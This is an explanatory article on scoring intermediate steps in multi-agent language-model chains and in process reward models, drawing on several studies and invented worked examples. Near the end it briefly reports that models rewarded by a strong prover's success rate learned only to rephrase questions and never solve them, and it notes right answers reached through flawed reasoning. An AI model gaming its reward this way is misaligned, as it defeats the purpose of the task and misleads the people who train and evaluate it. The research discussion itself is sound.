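# Scoring intermediate outputs in multi-agent reasoning chains: local correctness or effect on the final answer

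## What does it mean to score one step of a multi-agent chain?

A multi-agent chain is a set of language models that work on one task in sequence, each reading what earlier ones wrote. A planner might break a problem into steps, a solver carry them out, and a checker review the answer. Engineers build such chains for programming, web research and data analysis, and they can usually grade the final output by running a program's tests or comparing an answer with a known one. Intermediate outputs are harder to grade, because a sound plan can leave the solver stuck, and a flawed plan can lead to a correct answer if a later agent fixes the mistake. Anyone who scores the plan has to decide whether to measure its correctness or its effect on the final answer.

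### The chain as a graph

*MASPO* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a method for improving the prompts of agents that work together, describes such a system as a directed graph. Each node is an agent, and an arrow from the planner to the solver means that the planner's output becomes part of the solver's input. The graph may be a straight line, or it may branch, as when two solvers work in parallel and another agent merges their answers.

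Each agent has a prompt, which fixes its role; an input, which joins the task and the outputs of the agents that point to it; and an output of its own. In symbols, agent $i$ writes

$$a_i = f_i(p_i, h_i)$$

where $f_i$ is the language model, $p_i$ the prompt, $h_i$ the task and earlier messages that the agent reads, and $a_i$ its message. A message is the whole text that the agent hands on, whether that is a paragraph, a piece of code or a call to a tool. Language models usually pick their words with some randomness, so the same prompt and input can yield different messages on different runs.

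Agents often see only part of what the others see. In *From Agents to Edges*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) use a line of four agents. All four receive the question, but only the first two receive evidence, and each message goes only to the next agent. If the first agent leaves out a fact that only it has seen, no later agent can look it up.

### One result for many messages

Each run has a result $R$, which is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is not. Checking the final answer usually requires a reference answer, a known correct answer that the evaluator can see but the agents cannot. The chain's final accuracy is the average of $R$ over many tasks.

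$R$ is one bit of information about the entire run. If the chain of planner, solver and checker fails, $R$ is 0 whether the planner misled a competent solver, the solver botched a good plan, or the checker overturned a right answer. Yang, Mallick and colleagues (2025) note in *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* that a successful run, where $R$ is 1, may still contain redundant or irrelevant messages. They also object to marking every message after the first error as bad, since a later agent may repair the error.

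Researchers call this problem credit assignment, which means working out how much each message or agent contributed to the result. Game-playing programs have long faced it, because they learn whether they won or lost but not which moves deserve the credit. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment for language models, Zhang (2026) explains that when a long run receives only a single final reward, one wrong tool call on the third turn draws the same penalty as dozens of correct actions after it. With several agents, credit can be assigned at more levels. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) distinguishes eight, from the whole team down to the single token (a word or fragment of a word), with roles and messages in between.

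### Four things a score can measure

Local correctness concerns whether a message's statements are true, its reasoning valid and its content faithful to the agent's role, regardless of what follows. Where no program can test this, developers often use a judge, a language model prompted to score an output or choose the better of two. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists three common formats: a mark for a single response, a comparison of two responses, and a score against a reference answer. A reference gives the judge a target for correctness and coverage. According to *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025), it also helps to discourage a preference for wordy answers. However, intermediate messages seldom come with a reference. The evaluator may know that the answer to a problem is 144, but many different plans lead to that answer, so it can't serve as a reference for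 judging a plan.

A score can instead measure the message's effect on the next agent. The evaluator gives the plan to the solver and looks at what the solver produces, which takes one more model call and shows whether the plan was usable. This is a form of lookahead evaluation, which scores a message by what one or more later agents produce after reading it. Wang and colleagues combine local quality, the effect on the next agents and the effect on the final output into one score.

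The effect on the final answer is how much the message changes the chance that the whole chain ends correctly. *Wrong but Useful* (Yang, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) separates this effect from local correctness. It labels a message correct or incorrect by the answer the message proposes, and defines the message's "trajectory value" as the receiving agent's chance of success with the message minus its chance without it. This value can be positive for an incorrect message and negative for a correct one. It depends on the message's text, which model reads it, and what else is in that model's context.

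Finally, one can score an agent by how much its presence changes the result. *Agents that Matter* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) treats the agents as players in a cooperative game, in which the worth of each possible group is the expected result when only that group takes part. Leave-one-out scoring removes one agent, keeps the rest and records the change. The Shapley value averages an agent's contribution over all the groups it could join. Lu and colleagues insist that neither number is a universal measure of importance, because each depends on which outcome the evaluator measures, which groups the evaluator averages over, and what the evaluator does to the agent. Instead of removing the agent, for example, the evaluator could swap its model or rewrite its prompt.

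### Expected reward before and after a message

The exact vocabulary for the effect on the final answer comes from reinforcement learning, the study of how agents learn by trial and error from rewards. OpenAI's *Part 1*, an introduction to the field's key concepts, defines a policy as the rule by which an agent chooses its actions, and a value as the total reward to expect from some point onward if everyone keeps to a given policy. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, carry these ideas over to teams of language models. They treat a run as a series of decision points. At each of them one agent reads a context $h$ and writes one message $a$; then the rest of the chain runs, and the reward $R$ arrives at the end. Three quantities follow:

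$$Q(h,a) = \mathbb{E}[R \mid h, a]$$

$$V(h) = \mathbb{E}[R \mid h]$$

$$A(h,a) = Q(h,a) - V(h)$$

$Q(h,a)$ is the expected final reward once the agent has written message $a$. $V(h)$ is the expected final reward just before the agent writes, averaged over the messages it might produce. The advantage $A(h,a) = Q(h,a) - V(h)$ is how much message $a$ raises or lowers the expected final reward compared with the agent's usual output at that point. When the reward is 1 or 0, $Q$ and $V$ are probabilities of a correct final answer.

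$V$ is the average of $Q$ over the messages the agent might write, each weighted by its probability. Advantages at one decision point therefore average to zero, and a message can have a positive advantage only if some alternative has a negative one. If an agent always writes flawless and equally useful messages, each message has an advantage of zero.

An evaluator can estimate $Q$ from continuations, also called rollouts, but cannot determine it from the text alone. A continuation is one run of the remaining agents from a given message to the final answer, and the average result of many continuations approaches $Q$. The estimate is specific to the agents that ran the continuations. Zhang warns that a different later agent, alternative message or reward defines a different quantity, and that researchers should not combine these quantities into one unspecified number called "credit".

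### An invented example: two plans for one solver

In an invented example, a delivery firm asks a chain made up of a planner, a solver and a checker what it spent on fuel last week. Only the planner has access to the trip log, which records 5 trips of 240 kilometres each, fuel use of 8 litres per 100 kilometres and a price of 1.50 euros a litre. The firm therefore drove 1,200 kilometres, used 96 litres and spent 144 euros. The solver receives the question and the plan. The checker receives both, along with the solver's answer, which it may replace.

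Plan A has the solver multiply the trip length of 240 kilometres by the number of trips, convert the distance to litres at 8 per 100 kilometres, and multiply by 1.50. These steps are correct, but the plan doesn't include the number of trips. Plan B includes every figure but wrongly puts the total for 5 trips of 240 kilometres at 1,020 kilometres. A solver that uses this total gets 122.40 euros.

With plan A the solver has to guess. It often assumes one trip per working day, and so reaches 144 euros with probability 0.40. With plan B it usually copies the false total, and reaches 144 with probability only 0.20. Assume that the checker never spoils a right answer. It can do little for a wrong answer that grew out of plan A, because it does not know the number of trips either, and it repairs such an answer with probability 0.10. After plan B it only has to redo one multiplication, and it repairs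 a wrong answer with probability 0.75. The chance of a correct final answer is the chance that the solver is right plus the chance that the solver is wrong and the checker repairs the error:

- Plan A: 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.10 = 0.46
- Plan B: 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.80

A judge who marks only whether the plans' statements are true prefers plan A, and so does an evaluator who stops at the solver. But plan B does much better on the final answer. Wang and colleagues call this kind of conflict "local-global misalignment", in which an output looks better locally but the next agent or the final answer does not improve.

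If the planner writes each plan half the time, $V$ is 0.63, and the advantages are −0.17 for plan A and +0.17 for plan B.

The ranking reverses if we replace the checker with one that seldom redoes any arithmetic and repairs a wrong answer with probability 0.10 after either plan. Plan A still ends in a correct answer with probability 0.46, but plan B's probability drops to 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.28, even though neither plan has changed. Plan B is the better message only if the checker repairs more than 32.5% of the wrong answers that follow it.

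The value of the planner's presence is a separate quantity. Suppose that with a blank plan the chain guesses the right answer with probability 0.05. In the chain with the careful checker, the planner's presence is then worth 0.63 − 0.05 = 0.58. Compared with a blank plan, plan A raises the probability of a right answer by 0.41 and plan B raises it by 0.75. Each figure is the plan's advantage plus 0.58. Chen and colleagues make the general point that comparison with a blank message includes the value of the agent's presence as well as that of its message, which adds the same amount to every alternative's score at that decision point without changing their order.

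| Score | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Local correctness | correct, but omits a quantity | contains an error |
| Solver right after reading the plan | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| $Q$, careful checker | 0.46 | 0.80 |
| Advantage, careful checker | −0.17 | +0.17 |
| Gain over a blank plan, careful checker | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| $Q$, cheap checker | 0.46 | 0.28 |
| Advantage, cheap checker | +0.09 | −0.09 |

One could call plan A incorrect, since a planner's job includes passing on the figures, and a judge told to look for missing quantities might well notice that the plan doesn't state the number of trips. But the judge has to reason about the next agent to decide whether that is a gap, because the plan needs to state the number only if the solver cannot see the trip log.

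Lin and colleagues give a similar case. The first agent holds the values 10 and 10 and truthfully reports a mean of 10. The second agent holds the value 100 and must find the mean of all three values, which is 40. It cannot weight the reported mean properly without knowing how many values that mean covers. Even if it knows, it can mistakenly average 10 and 100 to get 55. The correct answer depends on the first agent sending the count and the second agent using it, so a score for the first agent's message partly reflects the second agent's skill.

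### What the scores are for

One use of step scores is to choose among several candidate plans during a run, so that the system passes only the best one to the next agent. The system has no reference answer at that point, so it must rely on a judge or some other estimate. This is easier than full credit assignment because all the candidates share the same context $h$, so ranking them by $Q$, by advantage or by gain over a blank plan gives the same order.

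Developers also use scores to improve prompts, where the average over many tasks matters more than the score of any one message. Wang and colleagues test a new prompt for one agent by comparing the outputs it leads to with those from the old prompt. Lin and colleagues revise the sender's and receiver's instructions together, and accept or reject a change based on the quality of the chain's final output.

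Training changes the model itself, making messages with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Chen and colleagues use their estimates this way. The zero point matters here because, in the chain with the careful checker, a trainer who rewarded the gain over a blank plan would reinforce plan A whenever the planner wrote it. Plan B would still come to dominate with enough samples, because its reward is larger, but the learning signal would be noisier.

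Fault-finding starts from a run that has already failed. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) call a mistake decisive if correcting it, and letting the later steps follow from the correction, would have turned the failure into a success. If a run has several decisive mistakes, they blame the earliest. By this definition, the slip in plan B is decisive in a run where the solver copies 1,020 and the checker accepts the answer, but not in runs where the checker catches it. Fault-finding also requires comparing different agents, unlike choosing between two plans. Scores from removal are risky for such comparisons because they add a fixed amount that differs between decision points, so a planner can outscore a checker merely because the chain cannot do without a plan.

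## Can a correct step spoil the final answer, and a flawed step lead to a right one?

A message can be right or wrong, and so can the final answer that follows it. All four combinations occur in practice, for the reasons in this table.

| | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Message right | Later agents use the message, or would have succeeded without it | The message omits something the next agent needs, the next agent misreads it or cannot use its format, or a later agent makes a new mistake |
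| Message wrong | A later agent repairs or ignores the error, or the error is too small to matter | The error carries through, or the run would have failed anyway |

A correct message can lead to a wrong final answer, as with the delivery firm's plan A and the truthful mean in Lin and colleagues' example. The firm's plan B is a wrong message, but a careful checker usually repairs it. A single language model can also reach a right answer through flawed reasoning, but a chain adds a second agent that may notice the mistake.

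One run isn't enough to tell what a message contributed. Plan B sometimes fails even with the careful checker, and a right message may precede a right answer that the chain would have reached anyway. Counting the combinations of right and wrong steps and answers shows how often the two disagree, but finding the cause requires an experiment that changes one input and keeps the rest fixed.

### How often a correct plan leads to success

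Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Imaging-101*, scored plans, code and final results on the same 57 tasks. The tasks come from computational imaging, which turns indirect measurements, such as the signals of an MRI scanner, into a picture. Each model took three separate tests:

- **Planning.** The model reads the task description and writes a plan. A language model lists the differences from a reference plan, and two experts then pass or fail the plan's preparation of the data, its physics and its solving method. The plan counts as correct only if both experts pass all three.
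- **Functions.** The model receives the reference plan and writes the program's functions, each of which has its own test.
- **End to end.** A multi-agent system built on the model receives the description and the data, writes the whole program and runs it. It may revise the program for up to five rounds. It succeeds if its image is almost as accurate as the reference solution's.

The breakdown below is for Claude Opus 4.6, the most successful of the seven models in the end-to-end test. Each cell gives the share of tasks on which the end-to-end run succeeded.

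| | Plan correct | Plan incorrect | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All functions correct | 5 of 7 (71.4%) | 1 of 6 (16.7%) | 6 of 13 (46.2%) |
| Some function incorrect | 8 of 22 (36.4%) | 3 of 22 (13.6%) | 11 of 44 (25.0%) |
| All tasks | 13 of 29 (44.8%) | 4 of 28 (14.3%) | 17 of 57 (29.8%) |

Success was three times as common on tasks with a correct plan as on tasks with a wrong one, a gap that chance alone would produce about 2% of the time (Fisher's exact test). Yet the run failed on 16 of the 29 tasks with a correct plan, and 12 of the 17 successes came on tasks where the plan or some function was wrong. Predicting success whenever the experts judged the plan correct, and failure otherwise, would have been right for 37 of the 57 tasks, while predicting failure every time would have been right for 40.

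The inner cells are too small to support much more. An exact 95% confidence interval runs from 29% to 96% for the 5 of 7, and from under 1% to 64% for the 1 of 6. Chen, Ying and colleagues conclude that a correct plan matters more than correct functions, because the drop from 44.8% to 14.3% is larger than the drop from 46.2% to 25.0%. But only 13 tasks had all functions correct, so one task changes that group's rate by almost eight points.

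The separate tests also limit what the table can show about cause. The end-to-end system never received the plan that the experts had judged, and had to work out its own approach. The function test supplied a correct plan, so passing it shows that the model can write the code when told what to do. The table therefore compares how well a model handles the parts of a task with how well it handles the whole. Some of the link between the two may exist because both go well on easy tasks.

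### Which errors get repaired

The individual cases in *Imaging-101* show the mechanism more clearly. In one, the system had to reconstruct a cross-section from 30 X-ray views. Its functions failed their tests because they used the wrong conventions for projecting and scaling the image. In the end-to-end run, these errors caused mismatched array shapes and a visibly large reconstruction error. The system used that feedback to produce a consistent program by the fifth round.

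Another task was to produce a video of a black hole. The reference method models how the image shifts smoothly between frames, but Claude's plan instead assumed that each frame equals the last plus random noise. Experts marked the plan wrong, but the run passed without any repair because the test video contained only slow motion. The result was noticeably worse than the reference but still within the margin, so a stricter margin or a faster-moving test video could have made the same plan fail.

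Other errors don't crash the program. In an MRI task, every model left out a step that corrects for the uneven sensitivity of the scanner's coils. The program ran normally and produced an image that was too dark in some regions and too bright in others. When Chen, Ying and colleagues repeated the task 50 times, Claude made this mistake in 47 runs. Later steps are far more likely to fix an error that crashes the program than one that produces a plausible but wrong image.

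Two of the seven tasks with a correct plan and correct functions still failed end to end. Chen, Ying and colleagues attribute this to integration, because data shapes, variable names and interfaces have to match across several files, and neither a review of the plan nor a test of one function checks that they do.

### Stages that pass alone and fail together

*A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline* (Horstmann, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in a longer sequence. The pipeline analyses videos of flies whose neurons researchers have switched on or off with light. Its seven stages run from tracking each fly's body to testing statistically whether the intervention changed how long the flies' legs stay on the ground. A single coding agent wrote all the stages, so this is not strictly a multi-agent chain, but each stage depends on earlier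 outputs in the same way.

Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6 passed the last stage in all three trials when it was given correct inputs and had only that stage to write. It failed the last stage in all three trials when it had to build the whole pipeline, with full instructions for every stage. Codex running GPT-5.4 passed the last stage in one of three trials when it wrote only that stage, and never passed it when it built the whole pipeline.

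Horstmann and colleagues kept the agents' programs and replaced some of their inputs with correct ones to find out where the pipelines failed. Scores are averages over three trials, and 1 is a pass.

| Inputs to the agent's own pipeline | Claude Code, last stage | Codex, last stage |
|---|---|---|
| Everything from the agent's own stages | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| Correct body tracking, the rest its own | 0.53 | 0.33 |
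| Correct inputs from all earlier stages | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| Last stage written in isolation | 1.00 | 0.73 |

Correcting the body tracking output barely helped, even though every agent failed that stage in isolation, and the last stage still failed every time. When all the earlier outputs were corrected, scores rose sharply, and two of Claude Code's three trials and one of Codex's passed. Most of the failure therefore came from the stages between body tracking and the last one. Claude Code's last stage also seems to have been slightly worse than the version it wrote in isolation, though three trials are too few to be sure.

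Horstmann and colleagues graded several of the stages in between on separate test data that did not depend on earlier stages, and those scores fell too, so inherited bad data was not the only cause. In keypoint tracking, which locates 21 points on each fly's body, Claude Code's average dropped from 1.38 in isolation to 0.70 in the full pipeline. The agents trained their models for less time, left out techniques they had used when working on one stage, and often saved files in a form that the evaluator could not load. An agent that writes a good message in a test may write a worse one as part of a larger job, so evaluators need to score the message written in the actual run.

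### How often later agents repair or damage an answer

In *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, Barrak (2025) followed answers through a chain of three agents. A planner proposed an answer to a multiple-choice question, an executor read the question and the proposal and gave its own answer, and a critic read both answers and gave the final one. Barrak calls it a repair when an agent changes the previous agent's wrong answer to a right one, and harm when it does the reverse. The experiment used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in eight arrangements.

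Barrak reports repair and harm as percentages for each model and role, from 1.27% to 10.01% for repair and from 0.25% to 1.90% for harm. These look low because they are shares of all questions, including the many that the previous agent had already answered correctly. Although Barrak describes them as totals over all experiments, every one of them matches a whole number of cases on a single benchmark, the 263 exam questions of AGIEval. The implied counts also add up to the final accuracies that Barrak reports for that benchmark. Across the eight arrangements, which make 2,104 runs, they are:

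| Agent | Repaired | Harmed | Wrong answers afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | – | – | 377 |
| Executor | 101 | 11 | 287 |
| Critic | 78 | 19 | 228 |

Executors and critics each repaired 27% of the wrong answers they received. Executors spoiled 0.6% of the right ones, and critics spoiled 1.0%. At least 149 of the planner's 377 wrong answers (40%) were followed by a right final answer, even if every spoiled answer had been repaired earlier or was repaired later by a critic. At most 30 of the planner's 1,727 right answers (1.7%) were followed by a wrong final answer.

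In *Imaging-101*, by contrast, more than half of the correct plans were followed by a failed run. The difference lies largely in what the message contains. Barrak's planner passes on a complete answer, so when that answer is right, later agents only have to keep it. A plan for an imaging program leaves most of the work undone, and each later step can go wrong. Local correctness tracks the final result much more closely when the message already contains the final answer.

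A repair in Barrak's sense doesn't show that the executor found the planner's mistake, because the executor also sees the question and may have solved it while ignoring the proposal. The rates also don't rank the models by skill at correction, because the executors followed different planners. Claude made 79 of the executors' 101 repairs, but in one of its three arrangements it followed GPT-4o, which made by far the most planning errors and so left the most to repair. Gemini, as executor, followed only Claude or itself.

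### Steps that a run never reaches

The four combinations assume that the step took place. *Beyond End-to-End Success* (Shao, Fang and colleagues, 2026) shows how misleading that assumption can be when a run fails early. The study tested single agents on simulated computer-security tasks. The main task is meant to test whether an agent can retain and reuse information. The agent must find a value on one of several network services, take 2 to 20 other actions, and then use the value to gain access.

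Gemini 2.5 Flash found the value in only 6 of 15 runs and succeeded in 5 of those 6, so its low overall success rate is weak evidence of a poor memory. Shao and colleagues call reaching the relevant point "exposure", and they report the success rate among exposed runs alongside the overall rate. An evaluator who gave every failed run a zero for memory would be scoring a step that nine of the ten failed runs never reached.

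The agent often kept trying to log in to one service when it should have been browsing the others, so Shao and colleagues then tested whether a short, accurate message explaining which services used which protocol would help. Matched runs of the same task received a message of equal length with no useful content. The accurate message raised the share of runs that found the value from 65.5% to 95.4%, and final success from 64.4% to 94.3%.

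With the newer Gemini 3.7 Flash, the same message had the opposite effect. The value appeared in 79.1% of runs with the accurate message and 98.9% with the uninformative one, a difference far too large to be chance. Final success was also lower with the accurate message, at 30.8% against 44.0%, although that gap could be chance (p = 0.08). Shao and colleagues do not explain the reversal. The message came from the experimenters rather than another agent, but the result is still unusually direct evidence that a true statement can make a later step go worse. The uninformative message interrupted the agent in the same way, so the interruption alone cannot account for the harm.

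The models also failed at different points. Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded in 97.6% of the runs in which it found the value, compared with 36.1% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, so most of the newer model's failures came after it had found the value. An evaluator who concluded from the older model that finding the value was the hard part would have looked for the newer model's problem in the wrong place.

### An earlier version of the question in document retrieval

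Researchers on search systems faced the same choice between two standards before multi-agent chains became common. In retrieval-augmented generation, a search component finds documents and a language model reads them to write an answer. Researchers usually graded the search by whether each document was relevant to the question. *Evaluating Retrieval Quality in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Salemi and Zamani, 2024) introduced eRAG, which instead gives the language model one document at a time and grades the document by the resulting answer. On a set of common search questions, the best eRAG score had a rank correlation of 0.53 with the quality of the system's answers when the model read all 50 documents, compared with at most 0.22 for human relevance labels and 0.06 for labels from another language model. The method needs the reference answer and doesn't measure how documents work in combination.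 The correlation also fell as the number of documents grew.

Those experiments used language models that are tiny by current standards, and later tests of scores that need less computation gave mixed results. Ghosh, Mukhopadhyay and Chatterjee (2026), in *Assessing the Downstream Utility of Evidence-Aware Retrieval in RAG*, had a language model judge whether each passage contained evidence that helps answer the question, without running the answering model. Choosing a search system by this score improved the final answers when the prompt asked the answering model to cover many distinct facts, but not under a more standard prompt. The score also did not predict answer quality on new topics. In contrast, *Beyond Relevance* (2026) found that a score based on how many of the needed facts the retrieved text contains reliably predicted answer quality, especially when search and answer had the same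 goal, but that the link could weaken in more complex systems that search and write in several rounds.

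## What did research on single-model reasoning find about scoring steps by correctness or by chance of success?

Researchers faced the same choice when they trained language models to solve mathematics problems. A model writes its solution as a series of steps, and a program can compare the final answer with a known one. An outcome reward model is a second model that uses the whole solution to predict whether the final answer is right. A process reward model scores every step instead. Training a process reward model requires a label for each step, and researchers have obtained these labels from people, from judges and from continuations of the solution.

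### Labels from people and from judges

For *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people label about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions. Labellers marked a step negative if it was wrong or unreasonable, neutral if it was correct and easy to check but did not advance the solution, and positive if it was correct and did advance it. The labels therefore contained some information about usefulness as well as validity, but counting neutral steps as good rather than bad changed the resulting system's accuracy by less than one percentage point. Labellers stopped at the first negative step, which kept labelling costs down.

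A judge can do the same job with less compute. It reads the problem and the solution and marks each step as valid or not, without having to finish the solution.

### Labels from continuations

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, defined the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. Their method cuts the solution off after the step, has a model finish it $N$ times, and counts how many of the $N$ final answers are right. If $k$ are right, the step gets one of two labels:

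$$y_{\text{soft}} = \frac{k}{N} \qquad\qquad y_{\text{hard}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } k \geq 1 \\ 0 & \text{if } k = 0 \end{cases}$$

The soft label estimates $Q(h,a)$, where $h$ is the problem with the earlier steps and $a$ is the step. The hard label records only whether any continuation succeeded. If each of $N$ continuations from the step succeeds with probability $q$, the hard label is 1 with probability $1-(1-q)^N$, so a good label becomes more likely as $N$ grows. A step with a one-in-ten chance of success gets a good label 34% of the time with four continuations and 57% of the time with eight.

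Wang, Li and colleagues compared their labels with their own judgements of 160 steps from grade-school problems. The hard labels matched those judgements 86% of the time with four continuations, but less often as the number of continuations rose, which the researchers attribute to false positives. The soft labels kept getting closer to the human judgements as the number increased.

An invented problem shows how the two kinds of label can disagree. A car drives 60 kilometres to a town at 30 km/h and returns at 60 km/h. What is its average speed? It covers 120 kilometres in 3 hours, so the answer is 40 km/h, but a careless solver averages the two speeds and gets 45. Suppose that the model that writes the continuations reaches 40 in a quarter of its attempts from the problem alone. Here are three possible first steps:

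| First step | Valid? | Chance of a right final answer | Chance of a good hard label, $N = 8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car drives out at 30 km/h and back at 60 km/h. | yes, but only restates the problem | 0.25 | 90% |
| The trip out takes 2 hours and the trip back takes 1 hour. | yes | 0.95 | over 99% |
| The town is 30 km away, so the trip out takes 1 hour and the trip back takes half an hour. | no | 0.85 | over 99% |

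The last step gets the distance wrong, but average speed doesn't depend on the distance, so 60 kilometres in an hour and a half still gives 40 km/h. The step also leads the model away from averaging the speeds. A careful person would mark it as the first error, but its soft label would be more than three times that of the true restatement, and its hard label would almost always be good.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

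Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, trained a 70-billion-parameter model on grade-school word problems to measure how much the choice of feedback matters. One version learned to imitate solutions written by people, which counts as process-based feedback because the solutions include every step. The other learned from its own solutions that reached the right answer. Each version then generated 96 solutions per problem, and the system chose one by majority vote or with a reward model.

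| Training | How the system chose a solution | Wrong final answers | Flawed reasoning among right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Final answers only | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

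Final accuracy was nearly the same under both kinds of training, but the model that learned only from final answers more often reached its answers by faulty reasoning. One of its solutions correctly found that a character uses 12 face masks in two days, but stated along the way that "there are 2 days in a day". The rates of flawed reasoning are rough because the raters often disagreed. Under majority voting, the 19.8% rate would fall to 7.9% if an error counted only when both raters marked it, and rise to 31.7% if one rater were enough.

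The outcome reward model was trained only on labels for whether the final answer was right, yet its scores agreed with human step labels 85% of the time and with those outcome labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step is easier for a model than working out the answer. They warn that the result may be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step seldom leads to the right answer.

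On harder problems, step labels also improved final accuracy. Lightman and colleagues used reward models to choose among 100 solutions to each question from recent science and mathematics exams. The process reward model picked a right answer for 72.9% of questions, the outcome reward model for 63.8%, and majority voting for 61.3%. Because the two reward models had been trained on different solutions, the team also ran a smaller comparison using the same solutions for both, with the large process reward model labelling them instead of people. Step labels again gave better results. The team attributes this to easier credit assignment, since a step label shows where a solution went wrong. They also see process supervision as a safety measure because it rewards reasoning that people endorse.

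These experiments compared step labels with labels for whole solutions, so they did not show that human labels are better than continuation labels. Wang, Li and colleagues got more right answers on competition problems with their continuation labels than with Lightman's human labels. But the continuation dataset was four times as large, and the human labels were for solutions written by a different model.

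### The same solutions with different labels

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) compared the labelling methods more closely in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*. They labelled the steps of 860,000 solutions once with continuations and once with a judge, then trained a process reward model on each set of labels. They trained a third model on Lightman's human labels. They tested each model in two ways. In the first test, the model picked one of eight solutions to each problem, and its score was the share of picks with the right final answer, averaged over seven sets of problems. In the second, the ProcessBench benchmark, the model had to find the first wrong step in a solution or report that there was none. The score for this test, F1, combines accuracy on flawed solutions with accuracy on sound ones, and is low if either is low.

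| Source of the step labels | Training samples | Right answers, choosing one of eight | F1 for finding the first error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Judge | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

The order reverses between the two tests. The evidence from the second is much stronger, since the scores differ by 16 points there and by only one point in the first. In the first test, a majority vote among the eight solutions also beat all three models, with 66.2%. The human labels covered other problems and another model's solutions, so the fairest comparison is between the judge and the continuations.

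Zhang and colleagues explain the result by distinguishing two kinds of model. In their terms, a process reward model judges whether the current step is correct, which doesn't depend on later steps. A value model predicts whether the solution will succeed, which also depends on the model that finishes it. Continuation labels train a value model, even if the developer intends to use it to find errors. The model that writes the continuations may recover from a wrong step or fail after a right one, and in either case the step gets the wrong label.

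Scoring by correctness and scoring by chance of success differ most clearly on solutions that reach the right answer despite a flawed step. Every continuation from the end of such a solution succeeds, because the solution already contains the right answer. A process reward model trained on Math-Shepherd's labels found the error in 3.8% of these cases on average, versus 38.2% for the same base model trained on human labels.

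The distinction also affects how to combine step scores into a score for the whole solution. If each score is the probability that a step is valid, multiplying the scores reasonably estimates the probability that all the steps are valid. Multiplying chances of success makes no sense, because each already takes the rest of the solution into account. A solution whose chance of success rises from 0.3 to 0.6 to 1 has succeeded, but the product of those scores is 0.18. For models trained on continuation labels, Zhang and colleagues got better results by using only the last step's score.

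They then combined the two methods, keeping a solution for training only if the judge and the continuations placed the first error at the same step. This removed about 60% of the data, yet the model trained on the rest found errors about as well as one trained on all of the judge's labels. Agreement between the two unreliable labels apparently helped more than having more of either. A later version trained on more data reached an F1 of 73.5 and picked the right answer for 67.6% of problems, finally beating the majority vote.

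### Scoring the change in the chance of success

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rewarding Progress* that if the aim is a right final answer, a step's score need not measure correctness, because a model may need trivial or even wrong steps to reach that answer. They also object to using the chance of success itself, because it mixes the merit of a step with the merit of everything before it. A bad step in a promising solution can therefore outscore a good step in a poor one. In their example, a search program that can keep only two partial solutions retains one whose latest step lowered the chance of success by 0.05 and drops one whose latest step raised it by 0.20.

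They therefore score a step by its progress, which is the chance of success after the step minus the chance before it. This is the advantage defined earlier, with one addition. A separate model, the prover, writes the continuations:

$$A^{\mu}(h,a) = Q^{\mu}(h,a) - V^{\mu}(h)$$

Here $\mu$ is the prover, and $\pi$ below is the base model that the developer wants to improve. The full score for a step adds the prover's measure of progress to the base model's own chance of success, with a weight $\alpha$:

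$$Q^{\pi}(h,a) + \alpha\, A^{\mu}(h,a)$$

A separate prover is useful because the base model's own advantage adds nothing in reinforcement learning, where standard training on final answers already uses it. Also, if the base model nearly always fails, its chance of success is near zero before and after every step, so its advantages carry almost no information, and a weak prover has the same problem.

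A very strong prover fails for a different reason. In the problem about the car, it would answer 40 km/h after any of the three first steps or after none. Its chance of success is always close to 1, so progress is close to zero for both the restatement and the useful step. If the trainer rewards the prover's chance of success instead of its progress, the restatement earns nearly the full reward. When Setlur and colleagues tried this with strong provers, the resulting models only rephrased the question and never solved it.

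A useful prover therefore succeeds after some of the base model's steps and fails after others. It must also broadly agree with the base model about which steps help, or the two terms of the score will pull in opposite directions. A convenient way to make one is to let the base model try $K$ times and keep the best attempt. If one attempt succeeds with probability $q$, and the system can always recognise a right answer, the prover succeeds with probability $1-(1-q)^K$. The effect on measured progress depends on how hard the problem is, as two invented steps show:

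| Base model's chance before and after the step | Progress, $K = 1$ | Progress, $K = 4$ | Progress, $K = 32$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 → 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| 0.25 → 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.0001 |

More attempts make the useful step stand out on the hard problem, but on the easier one, 32 attempts nearly always succeed with or without that step. In the experiments, four attempts worked best for search with the smallest base model. The prover could also be weaker than the base model. With a 27-billion-parameter base model, a 9-billion-parameter prover gave better search results than the base model itself.

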